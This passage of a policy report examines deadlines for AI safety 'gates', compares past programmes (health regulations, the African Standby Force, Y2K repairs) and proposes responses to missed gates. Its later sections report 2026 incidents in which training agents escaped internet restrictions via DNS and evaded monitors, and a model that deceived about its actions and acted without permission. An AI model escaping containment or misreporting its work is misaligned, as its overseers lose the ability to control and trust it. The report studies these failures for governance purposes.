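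Legislators also prevented a breach by postponing the deadline more than a year, since companies that missed the original August 2026 date would no longer be violating the act. They are entitled to do this, and enforcing rules that nobody can yet interpret would have been worse. But a developer that can move its own deadline for a voluntary gate can avoid a breach in the same way, without a parliament's consent.

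### Counting the slips

The count below covers only promises with a date, and it includes a promise twice if it slipped in two ways. It leaves out Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company withdrew, because it never had a date. It also leaves out the other changes the EU made to its act in 2026.

| Programme | Late | Weakened | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Roadmap | 1: the security prototype | 2: the prototype's physical controls, and the start of the 90-day limit for the Constitution | 1: the Constitution goal |
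| Seoul frameworks | 7: xAI's final version, and six frameworks still missing in 2025 | 1: xAI's danger thresholds | 0 |
| EU timetable | 4: the code, the standards and two sets of high-risk duties | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these entries depend on judgement. Someone who reads the prototype's first phase as only a list and an analysis could exclude the physical controls from the count. The six missing frameworks might belong under "withdrawn", since a company that never mentions its promise again has in effect dropped it.

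Late deliveries are the most common problem, but they are also the easiest to find, because anyone can check whether a framework exists. Readers could notice that Anthropic had changed when its 90-day period began only by comparing the February and July wording, which Anthropic had kept online. Most organisations don't keep earlier versions online, so the true number of weakened goals is probably higher than the number found.

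For the same reason, these totals can't be used to rank the organisations. Anthropic has four entries from twelve published goals, while Mistral has one entry for publishing nothing. Late deliveries may also be the least harmful kind of entry. A prototype that arrives in September instead of May can still provide protection, but if a company quietly makes a test easier, it may record a pass while a weakness remains.

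Two rules would make all three kinds easier to see. A developer should keep every earlier version of a goal public, as Anthropic does. It should also let the gate's outside judge decide whether a revision clarifies or weakens the goal, and publish that decision next to the new wording.

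## Deadlines met and missed in public health, peacekeeping and Year 2000 repairs

Staged programmes for AI safety are only a few years old, and few of the practices they cover have faced an emergency. In three older programmes, governments set deadlines for countries to be able to contain epidemics, for Africa to have a peacekeeping force on standby, and for US agencies to repair computers that would misread the year 2000. Real events later tested all three, so the reported results can be compared with what happened.

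### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on detecting disease outbreaks and stopping them from crossing borders. World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted the current version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. According to *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations*, the regulations require every country to maintain eight core capacities, including laboratories, disease surveillance and the ability to inform the public about risks.

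*Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security* describes the programme's two stages. Countries had until June 2009 to assess themselves and write a plan, and until June 2012 to meet the requirements. A country that needed longer could get two more years by giving a reason and submitting a plan. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that WHO's director-general could then grant another two. The rules therefore allowed a final date of 2016 from the start.

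Countries assessed their own progress each year, and most missed the 2012 deadline. *Toward a Common Secure Future* reports that, as of 2014, 64 of 193 countries said they had the core capacities, 81 had asked for more time and 48 hadn't replied. WHO gave all 81 until 2016. This second extension was supposed to be at the director-general's discretion, but granting it to every applicant effectively moved the deadline. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* reports that two-thirds of countries still hadn't met the requirements in 2015, and relays explanations including competing priorities, limited international support and weak oversight.

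Even 64 may be too high, because self-assessments are unreliable when nobody checks them. Countries also needed clearer targets. In July 2012, a month after the first deadline, Ijaz, Kasowski and colleagues (2012) were still arguing in *International Health Regulations* for specific goals and measurements, using four of the capacities as an example. Such goals would have been more useful in 2007, before countries wrote their plans.

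Self-reported averages can mislead as well. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*. But the number of countries reporting went from 22 to 19 to 26. Kiribati scored 64% in 2021, sent no report in 2022 and scored 40% in 2023, so its absence helped raise the 2022 average. An average across AI developers could mislead in the same way if the weakest developers could skip a year.

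### The Joint External Evaluation

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, several international commissions recommended better ways to build and assess these capacities. In 2016, WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The country first scores itself. Foreign experts then visit, question officials and look at the evidence, and the two sides agree on a score for each item. The scale runs from 1 to 5:

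| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity |
| 2 | Limited capacity |
| 3 | Developed capacity |
| 4 | Demonstrated capacity |
| 5 | Sustainable capacity |

The visits are clearly better than a questionnaire, but countries volunteer for them and help decide their own scores. A country that expects an embarrassing result can decline the visit or argue for a higher score. An AI gate could use a similar scale, as long as the outside assessor made the final decision on the score.

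### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

Researchers compared countries' preparedness scores with their results in the COVID-19 pandemic. Besides the JEE, they used the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries mostly from public information. The index came out in October 2019, just before the pandemic, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both then suffered heavy losses.

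*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index and the JEE with their reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths.

Scores from assessors who visited a country correlated strongly (0.82) with scores from researchers who read its documents, but neither predicted how the country would do in the first months of a real emergency. Agreement between two rankings of AI developers is therefore weak evidence that either ranking predicts how a developer would handle a crisis.

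Later research found serious problems with the early comparison, including under-reporting. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites an estimate that true deaths worldwide were at least three times the reported number. It found that better-prepared countries kept more complete records. A country with few laboratories could therefore seem to have a low death toll because nobody had tested the people who died.

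Age was another problem, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) accounted for age and for when the epidemic reached each country. They also used excess deaths, the number above normal for the period, which include deaths that doctors attributed to other causes. They concluded that being well prepared appeared harmful largely because the analysis was oversimplified.

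The result also changed over time. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) studied major European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries had lower death rates.

This reversal is encouraging, but the scores' correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the differences between countries. Vaccines had arrived by July 2021, so the later figure may partly reflect how quickly each country vaccinated. In July 2026, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues) still described the differences in excess deaths as incompletely explained. The pandemic also exposed weaknesses that the core capacities didn't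 cover, such as shortages of medical products.

Incident counts at AI developers could mislead in the same way, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them.

### The African Standby Force

The African Standby Force is a reserve of soldiers, police and civilians who stay in their own countries until the African Union (AU) sends them into a conflict. Two attempts to create such a force stalled in the 1990s, according to Aboagye's *A Stitch in Time Would Have Saved Nine* (2012). The AU tried again in 2003, with a plan for one brigade in each of five regions. Each brigade was to have about 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, according to the German research institute SWP (2008).

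The consultants who wrote the 2003 concept paper for the African Union proposed two phases, the first ending on 30 June 2005 and the second on 30 June 2010. They also set long-term targets for how fast the force should deploy after the AU approved a mission:

| Mission | Target |
|---|---|
| Military advice, observers or a simple peacekeeping force | 30 days |
| A complex peacekeeping mission with police and civilians | 90 days, with the soldiers able to deploy in 30 |
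| Intervention in an emergency such as genocide | 14 days |

These targets were much easier to test than the health capacities, since anyone can see whether troops have arrived by the fourteenth day. The consultants said that a force that can leave in 14 days needs a permanent, fully staffed headquarters, a full stock of supplies, and units that have all trained together in the field. They thought individual countries might be best placed to provide this.

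The AU did not meet most of the first phase's goals until 2010, when the second phase was supposed to end, and it moved the deadline for full capability to December 2015. In October 2010, it held the main event of the first AMANI Africa exercise. This was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff respond to a simulated crisis without moving troops. According to the African Union's *AMANI AFRICA II Final Planning Conference Concludes in South Africa*, it mainly tested policies and procedures at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and the evaluators found gaps to correct before the next exercise.

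A crisis in Mali in 2012 exposed the lack of a force that could deploy quickly. The AU then appointed a panel of experts under Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister. Addis Standard's *African Defense, Safety and Security Experts begin meeting in Addis Ababa* reports that the panel spent the second half of 2013 visiting the AU Commission and meeting the regional planners. The panel concluded, two years ahead of the deadline, that the force was unlikely to be ready in 2015 without major efforts from everyone involved.

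### AMANI Africa II and the declaration of readiness

AMANI Africa II, held in South Africa from 19 October to 7 November 2015, was a much larger exercise, with more than 6,000 participants. The South African Government's *Defence hosts AMANI AFRICA II field training exercise* (2015) gave the exercise's aims as evaluating the force's readiness and practising rapid deployment. In the scenario, participants recaptured territory from rebels in an invented country called Carana.

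*What next for the African Standby Force?*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reports that the soldiers performed better than in the first exercise and worked better with the police and civilians. But it also reports serious gaps. The police and civilian parts of the force did not function efficiently, the headquarters in Addis Ababa was weak, and there was no political process alongside the military one, although in a real crisis African leaders would first have to agree to act.

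The exercise also couldn't show that the force would be ready within 14 days, because the AU had spent years planning the exercise, which gave Angola, Algeria and Nigeria time to arrange aircraft for the troops. A fairer test would have been to pick a battalion without warning and ask for it to be at an airfield two weeks later.

The EU had agreed to pay for a communications system to carry orders from Addis Ababa to troops in the field. The contract was supposed to take 24 months, but the European Court of Auditors' *The African Peace and Security Architecture* (2018) found that delays had stretched it to 67, and that the AU had abandoned one of the exercise's main components as a result. An organiser who drops a test because the equipment isn't ready should record that part as a failure. Otherwise, the organiser may report a successful exercise after testing only the parts that were likely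 to succeed.

In 2016, the AU's committee on defence declared that the force had reached full operational readiness, so officially the programme had roughly met its revised date. The committee represents the states that supply the troops, so those states were in effect judging themselves.

The AU's leaders ordered a check on the regions' readiness in January 2016, but it did not take place until June to December 2017. The AU Commission and the regional organisations, which managed the programme, carried it out with another independent panel under Gambari, so the verification was only partly external. In southern Africa, regional planners presented details of each country's pledges and described their own shortcomings, according to Training for Peace's *Verification, Confirmation and Validation of African Standby Force Pledged Capabilities* (2017). The West African bloc submitted a self-assessment,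 according to the headline of Realnews' *ECOWAS submits Self Assessment Report on ESF to AU Verification Team*. Such evidence can show that a country has promised a battalion, but not how soon the battalion could leave.

The verification still revealed problems that the declaration had not mentioned. The Institute for Security Studies' *Is the African Standby Force any closer to being deployed?* reports that West, southern and East Africa had made significant progress, while Central and North Africa were behind. In January 2018, two years after the force was due to be fully ready, the African Union's *Decision on the Outcome of the Tenth Ordinary Meeting* asked everyone involved to support its "full operationalization".

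### How countries have used the force

By late 2018, the AU had never deployed the force, although African countries had sent peacekeepers to several conflicts. Some regional organisations have used their parts of it more successfully. After the Gambia's president refused to accept his election defeat in 2016, about 7,000 troops from the West African standby force prepared to enter the country. According to the EU's auditors, this threat, combined with diplomacy, resolved the crisis quickly and without reported casualties.

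Southern African countries later sent a mission to Mozambique. The AU did not recognise it as a Standby Force deployment until six months after it began, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Can a new agreement fix the African standby force coordination gap?*. The institute writes that neither this mission nor the one in the Gambia had the AU's prior approval, which the force's rules require.

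The training therefore had some value, but it didn't address the main obstacle, which was disagreement between the AU and the regional organisations about who could order a deployment and who would command it. They began work on an agreement in 2018 and expected to sign it the following year. They signed it in October 2026, as allAfrica's *AU, Regional Blocs Move to Strengthen African Standby Force* (2026) reports.

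The military gaps have also lasted. In May 2026, Amani Africa's *Update on the Operationalisation of the African Standby Force (ASF)* (2026) named West, southern and East Africa as the regions that had made notable progress, the same three as in 2017. In August, ten years after the declaration of full readiness, the African Union Peace and Security Council (2026), which decides on AU missions, listed airlift, supply bases and the readiness of pledged units among the problems that still needed urgent attention.

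An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it tested only how fast its engineers can disconnect a dangerous model. A gate on incident response should also test the decision to disconnect it, and the people who would make that decision should take part.

### Year 2000 repairs

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A benefits system might then miscalculate someone's age or stop working. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US agencies' spending for the president, supervised repairs at the 24 largest agencies. The agencies concentrated on "mission-critical" systems, those needed for their main work.

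The repairs had five phases:

| Phase | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Make managers understand the problem and assign people to it |
| Assessment | List the systems and decide which to repair, replace or retire |
| Renovation | Change the software or equipment |
| Validation | Test whether it handled the new dates correctly |
| Implementation | Put the repaired system back into use |

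OMB wanted agencies to finish the assessment by June 1997 and all the work on critical systems by 31 March 1999. The second date left nine months for late repairs and further tests before 2000 began.

Agencies supplied the figures that OMB published every quarter, and the first report shows why those figures needed checking. Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997) reported in July 1997 that no agency had said it was behind schedule. But in November 1998, four of the 24 agencies still hadn't finished the assessment due in June 1997, according to Route Fifty's *All critical government systems will be ready, Koskinen says* (1999).

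OMB publicly sorted the agencies into three groups according to whether it judged their progress adequate. Its *6th Quarterly Report*, with figures from August 1998, put seven agencies in the worst group, including the State Department, which OMB had moved down from a better one. GAO published guidance on testing and conducted its own reviews. By spring 1999, it had produced more than 90 reports and testimonies on the problem, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000* (1999). A House subcommittee under Stephen Horn, a Republican from California, gave agencies letter grades, which newspapers could report without explaining the software.

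Progress was slow at first and then much faster:

| Date of report | Critical systems ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| End of March 1999 | 92% |

The last figure comes from GAO (1999), which reported that the government had missed its goal of 100% and that 11 agencies were late with at least one system. By then, the agencies' reports were detailed enough to predict this fairly well. In early March, Route Fifty's *10 to miss Y2K deadline* (1999) reported that ten agencies would be late. An OMB official quoted in Nextgov's *OMB report* (1999) was confident that more than 90% of critical systems would be ready.

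The percentages should be read with some caution because the list of critical systems changed. Agencies counted 7,649 in 1997. According to OMB (1999), 1,354 systems, or 21%, were not ready in February 1999, which implies a total of about 6,400. Retiring an obsolete system is a good way to deal with its faults, but an agency could also improve its percentage by reclassifying a troublesome system as non-critical.

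OMB's explanation of the progress also deserves some doubt. OMB credited the Defense Department's leaders with "remarkable progress" after they made project managers responsible for the repairs. The department's share of ready systems rose 19 percentage points, from 53% in November 1998 to 72% in February 1999, but the share for the government as a whole rose 18 points in the same period. Making managers responsible is sensible, but these figures don't show that it made much difference.

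Systems repaired separately could still fail when agencies, banks and suppliers exchanged data. GAO therefore pressed for end-to-end tests, which follow a transaction through every system it uses. In spring 1999, firms and exchanges across the US securities industry practised trading as if the date had already changed. Electricity companies held national drills in April and September, in which staff practised running the grid without some of their normal communications.

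In July, after the March deadline had passed, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) reported that ten agencies still had critical systems that weren't ready, and that some were at high risk of not finishing. The deadline had left agencies nine months to catch up, and almost all critical systems were ready by the end of the year.

There were few serious failures on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily could not process information from some of its reconnaissance satellites, but benefit payments, air traffic control and the power grid continued to work. How much of this was due to the repairs is harder to say. Sceptics pointed out that some countries had spent much less and also had few problems. Those countries may have depended less on old computers, or have used software that American companies had already repaired. The outcome shows that the US government was ready enough, but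 not how much less work would have been sufficient.

### Which advantages AI developers could share

The Year 2000 repairs had three advantages that most safety programmes lack, the most obvious being a date that nobody could postpone. Congress could have extended the March deadline but could not have delayed the end of 1999, so an extension would have given managers no more time in practice. AI developers have no such date. The closest substitute is the start of a training run, but a developer can choose to start before its defences are ready.

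Developers can still copy the nine-month margin. A developer planning a large training run for October could require its defences against weight theft to pass an outside test by January, which would leave months for repairs if they failed. If the test took place the day before the run, a developer whose defences failed would have to choose between an expensive delay and an exception.

The agencies' second advantage was knowing what was wrong. They had to search in many places for essentially one fault, and it didn't change while people were repairing it. In AI, attackers adapt and models gain new abilities, so a developer that worked through a fixed list of repairs could finish on time and still be vulnerable to an attack that wasn't on the list.

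Some parts of AI security, such as Fernhill's inventory of its weights and the repair of faults that an external exercise finds, resemble the Year 2000 work. OMB's phases would suit both, and separating renovation from validation would be particularly useful. In February 1999, agencies had changed 96% of the systems under repair, but had tested only 87% and put 76% back into use. A developer that reports a fault as "fixed" could mean that it has changed the system, tested the change or put the system back into use.

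The third advantage was that agencies could test the repairs directly. Technicians could set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and see what happened. Nothing about the test would make the computer behave differently, and a repair that worked in March would generally work in December unless someone changed the system.

AI developers can rerun a recorded attack against a new filter almost as easily, but the result is less reliable, because attackers change their methods and models may recognise a test. End-to-end tests would help with more ordinary problems, such as gaps in where filters are applied. Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off in millions of chats with contractors, which testing the filters alone would not have revealed.

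### What separated the Year 2000 programme from the other two

All three programmes relied heavily on self-reporting, so that alone can't explain why two of them fell so far behind. The programmes differed mostly in what happened to the reports and how firm the deadlines were.

| | Health Regulations | Standby Force | Year 2000 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass condition | Eight broad capacities | Deployment within 14 to 90 days | Each critical system repaired, tested and in use |
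| Who checked the reports | Nobody at first; foreign experts from 2016 | Expert panels, working with the AU | OMB, GAO and Congress |
| Final date | Moved twice, under the rules | Moved from 2010 to 2015 | Could not move |
| Result | A third of countries claimed to be ready in 2014 | Declared ready in 2016, with major gaps | 92% of systems ready nine months early |

The US agencies also had a stronger reason to be honest. If an agency falsely claimed to have repaired its payment system, everyone would find out within days of 1 January 2000. A country that overstated its ability to contain an epidemic might not face one for decades. AI developers are more like the country, because a false claim about the security of model weights may never come to light, even if someone steals them. Unannounced external exercises can give staff some of the same reason to be honest, since they know that someone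 may soon test their claims.

The Year 2000 programme's public reports were more frequent and more specific. Every three months, they showed which agencies were behind, so the agencies' superiors could act before the deadline. The AU's 2013 panel gave it a good warning, but the AU published no comparable series of figures. In May 2026, its Peace and Security Council asked for a dashboard of the force's technical and logistical gaps, which would already have been useful in 2003.

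The measurable deployment targets didn't help the Standby Force, because nobody had to show that the force could meet them before it was declared ready. A clear pass condition therefore seems to need a judge who will insist on a test. Tests alone may not be enough either, since the AU's large exercises revealed many of the gaps that its council was still discussing a decade later.

However, three cases prove little, because they differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which differences mattered. The US government is rich and could give orders to its own agencies, while WHO and the AU depend on the consent of independent states, many of them poor. Repairing software may also be easier than building a public health system or assembling an army from dozens of countries. But money and authority don't guarantee success, since the US government's CMMC scheme for defence suppliers fell years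 behind schedule.

Frontier developers have far more money than most health ministries, and their managers can give orders, as OMB's agencies could. But as an industry they are more like the AU's members, because no common authority can make them all meet a deadline, and several have missed or weakened their own. The Year 2000 record is therefore a better guide to how a single developer might organise its repairs than to how rival developers would keep a shared schedule.

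## What to do when a gate is missed

When a developer misses a gate, the gate's judge can extend the date, grant a conditional pass, narrow what the developer may do, or stop the work until the developer passes. Whoever sets the gate should specify the response in advance, because once the date has passed, the developer may have a training run waiting and will probably argue for the mildest one.

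### Why dates slip

Suppose a roadmap has five successive gates, and the developer has an independent 80% chance of passing each one on time. The chance of passing all five on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer will probably miss at least one date even though each looks reasonable on its own.

| Chance of passing each gate on time | All of 3 gates | All of 5 gates | All of 10 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
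| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

To have an 80% chance of meeting all five dates, the developer would need about a 96% chance at each gate.

Real delays are rarely independent. If the same few engineers work on every gate, a staff shortage may delay several gates at once, so misses cluster and the chance of a roadmap with no misses is higher than 33%. But a delay at one gate can also leave less time for the next, which lowers that chance.

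The same problem arises within a single gate. A weight-theft exercise may need a working alarm, a dummy file, a signed contract and an available assessor. It can't begin until the last of these is ready, so finishing the other three early doesn't make it start any sooner.

### Setting dates from past delays

A developer can set more realistic dates by comparing how long its earlier projects took with how long it had planned for them, a method called reference-class forecasting. Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, divides the actual time by the planned time for each of its last ten security projects. From best to worst, the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.8.

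Fernhill's engineers expect the next gate to take six months. Half of the ten earlier projects took no more than 1.2 times as long as planned, so Fernhill has roughly an even chance of finishing within 7.2 months. Eight took no more than 1.6 times as long, so it has about an 80% chance of finishing within 9.6 months.

The list must include projects that Fernhill abandoned or hasn't finished, or Fernhill's record will look better than it is. A developer with few past projects can use figures from similar work elsewhere, though these may be discouraging. The African Union's communications system, for example, took 2.8 times as long as its contract allowed.

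Ten projects are too few to estimate a date that a gate has a 96% chance of meeting. For a roadmap of five gates, it is more practical to publish a realistic date for each and leave several spare months before the event that the last gate protects, as the Year 2000 programme did. If the forecast shows that a defence will arrive after the model that needs it, the developer should start work on the defence earlier or on the model later, because shortening the forecast would only hide the problem.

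### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how serious the failure is and whether it could cause harm before the developer repairs it.

| Response | When it is suitable | Who should decide | What to publish | How developers could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the date | Nothing dangerous depends on the practice yet, and the developer hasn't failed the test | The outside judge | Both dates, the reason, and the protection in the meantime | Asking again whenever the date approaches |
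| Grant a conditional pass | The remaining faults are minor and staff know how to fix them | The outside judge, after the test | The number and seriousness of the faults, the repair dates and the retest results | Calling a serious fault minor |
| Narrow the work | The failure makes one activity dangerous | The developer proposes limits and the judge approves them | What the developer may not do, any exceptions, and who checks | Giving up only work it had not planned to do |
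| Stop the work | The failure is serious and no narrower limit would contain the risk | Staff on duty can stop it, but only the judge can allow a restart | What has stopped, what continues, and the conditions for restarting | Exempting so much work that little stops |

Extensions are the easiest response to abuse because each one seems harmless. The World Health Organization granted extensions to all 81 countries that asked in 2014, and many still weren't ready when the extensions ended. A judge should grant no more than one extension, and a second delay should automatically lead to limits on the developer's work.

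OpenAI has used the third response with one of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control, then restored limited access. Narrowing the work let staff learn how the new safeguards performed, but outsiders would want to know how limited the access was and whether it grew.

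A judge can also limit how a developer uses its computing power. IFP proposes that if automated AI research becomes too risky, developers should move people and computing power to safety research or to serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares, such as 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the developer must publish. A developer gains little from disguising work on more capable models as safety research if its rivals can read the results. Requiring 100% for customers would leave no computing power for developing models, though staff could still look for ways to run existing ones more efficiently.

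The judge's power needs limits too. AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked. It suggests averaging the estimates of several assessors and giving each assessor the same weight at every company. A developer would then also gain less from pressuring any one assessor.

For Fernhill's gate on detecting a simulated theft, the rules might read:

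> If the developer misses or fails this gate, its next large training run will not start. The judge may grant one extension of up to 60 days, if the developer asks at least 30 days before the date and has not failed the test. The judge may grant a conditional pass only for faults that would not have let the thieves succeed. Within five working days of any decision, the judge will publish the reason, the new date and the limits that apply until then. The run may start only after the judge has repeated the part of the test the developer failed.

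### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The best recent evidence on missed gates comes from OpenAI, which held back several pieces of work in 2026 after its checks failed or gave uncertain results:

| Work held back | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face intrusion, and early signs that the new model Astra was dangerously good at cyberattacks | Paused for two weeks |
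| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action than in the previous model | Shelved |

The August pause was partly a narrowing of the work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff considered each type of work separately. Some work resumed under tighter controls, while many jobs involving Astra waited until staff could move them to more secure systems. Staff moved safety research first. The company wrote that the changes had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

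OpenAI said its largest run would wait until smaller ones had produced "more evidence of alignment", but did not say what test result would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted the run ten days later. At that point, outsiders had no published pass mark to compare with the results.

The August repairs proved inadequate, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. In September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services this way. Reviewers or monitors had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that the agent had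 not got out.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the run after detecting the problem. Its monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the run did not stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause work if they couldn't rule out a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, though this alert may not have had that rating.

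### The evidence for resuming

OpenAI decided not to put the September model back into training. Mediafax reports that it planned to start a new run with additional alignment work and tests, and that it had added two independent blocks, either of which should have prevented the escape. These were sensible repairs, but they addressed a route OpenAI already knew about.

To look for other routes out of its research systems, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how these agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training.

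According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding from its monitors. This is a rather weak pass condition because it allows routes that take effort and routes that the monitors can see. Accepting visible routes may be reasonable if staff can stop an agent quickly, but they had failed to do so less than two weeks earlier.

In November, OpenAI improved its ability to stop work by introducing Control Room, which can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. In September, the decision to stop took far longer than that, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that somebody or something must still make that decision. The article also notes that OpenAI has published no independent results.

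No outsider had to approve the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. METR and Redwood's review could not have replaced outside approval because, according to CNA, it covered the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI may have been right to resume, but it set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results itself. During the 11-day pause, an outside judge could have agreed on the pass condition with OpenAI, added a human attack team and published a short decision before training restarted.

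### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases

The shelved release is closer to an ordinary gate, because a model did badly on tests and the company did not release it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

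OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the failure, but this was not a hard test of its willingness to make sacrifices. The previous Astra model was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the new model's base for later models. Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that failed a test of whether it could harm other people.

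The day after news of the shelving, OpenAI published guidelines for writing "safety cases" before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI wants to use them earlier, so that staff have to argue that a training run is safe before they start it.

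The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says staff should avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them during training and monitor what they do. For example, staff should set a limit on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the model exceeds it. They should also keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines include written dissents describing how a run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff to the approvers, so that one level of management does not hold every veto.

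OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Within six weeks, however, the company required safety cases for some work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

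This is a real gate inside the company, and Control Room could help enforce it by refusing output to unauthorised jobs. Software can check that a job has been approved, but not whether the argument behind the approval is sound. OpenAI's own leaders also make the final decision under its *Preparedness Framework*. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A 2025 comparison, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, describes similar internal reviews at Google DeepMind.

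### Who could enforce a gate from outside

A developer that enforces its own gates may fall behind one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that employees from several leading developers signed a petition for coordinated pacing, and acknowledged that any company that slowed down alone would lose too much to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

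Shared gates would make it easier for developers to be careful. In a proposal reported on 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the company's figures, so developers might disagree about when a model has reached a limit.

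OpenAI has been reluctant to give an outside body the power to stop a release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes the company's proposal for a US government centre to evaluate the most capable models and recommend protections, but "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI's later proposal for international standards would not automatically create licences or required approvals either, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A body that can only make recommendations can't make a developer wait, although it is reasonable to worry that a licensing system could be slow or political.

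Laws, customers and insurers could supply some of the missing force:

| Source of pressure | Does it test a practice? | What a developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audits, from 2028 | Only if auditors observe or repeat the work as well as reading about it | Mainly its reputation, unless regulators act on the findings |
| California's registry of auditors | No, it only helps people identify auditors | Nothing directly |
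| California's rule on published frameworks | No, it requires a document and honesty about following it | Up to $1 million for each violation |
| The EU's AI Act | Partly: it requires documents, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Procurement | Yes, if the contract requires a test | Sales to that customer |
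| Insurance | Yes, if the insurer requires a test | Cover, or money through higher premiums |

Documents are easier to require than tests, and one document can meet several governments' requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers both California's law and the EU's.

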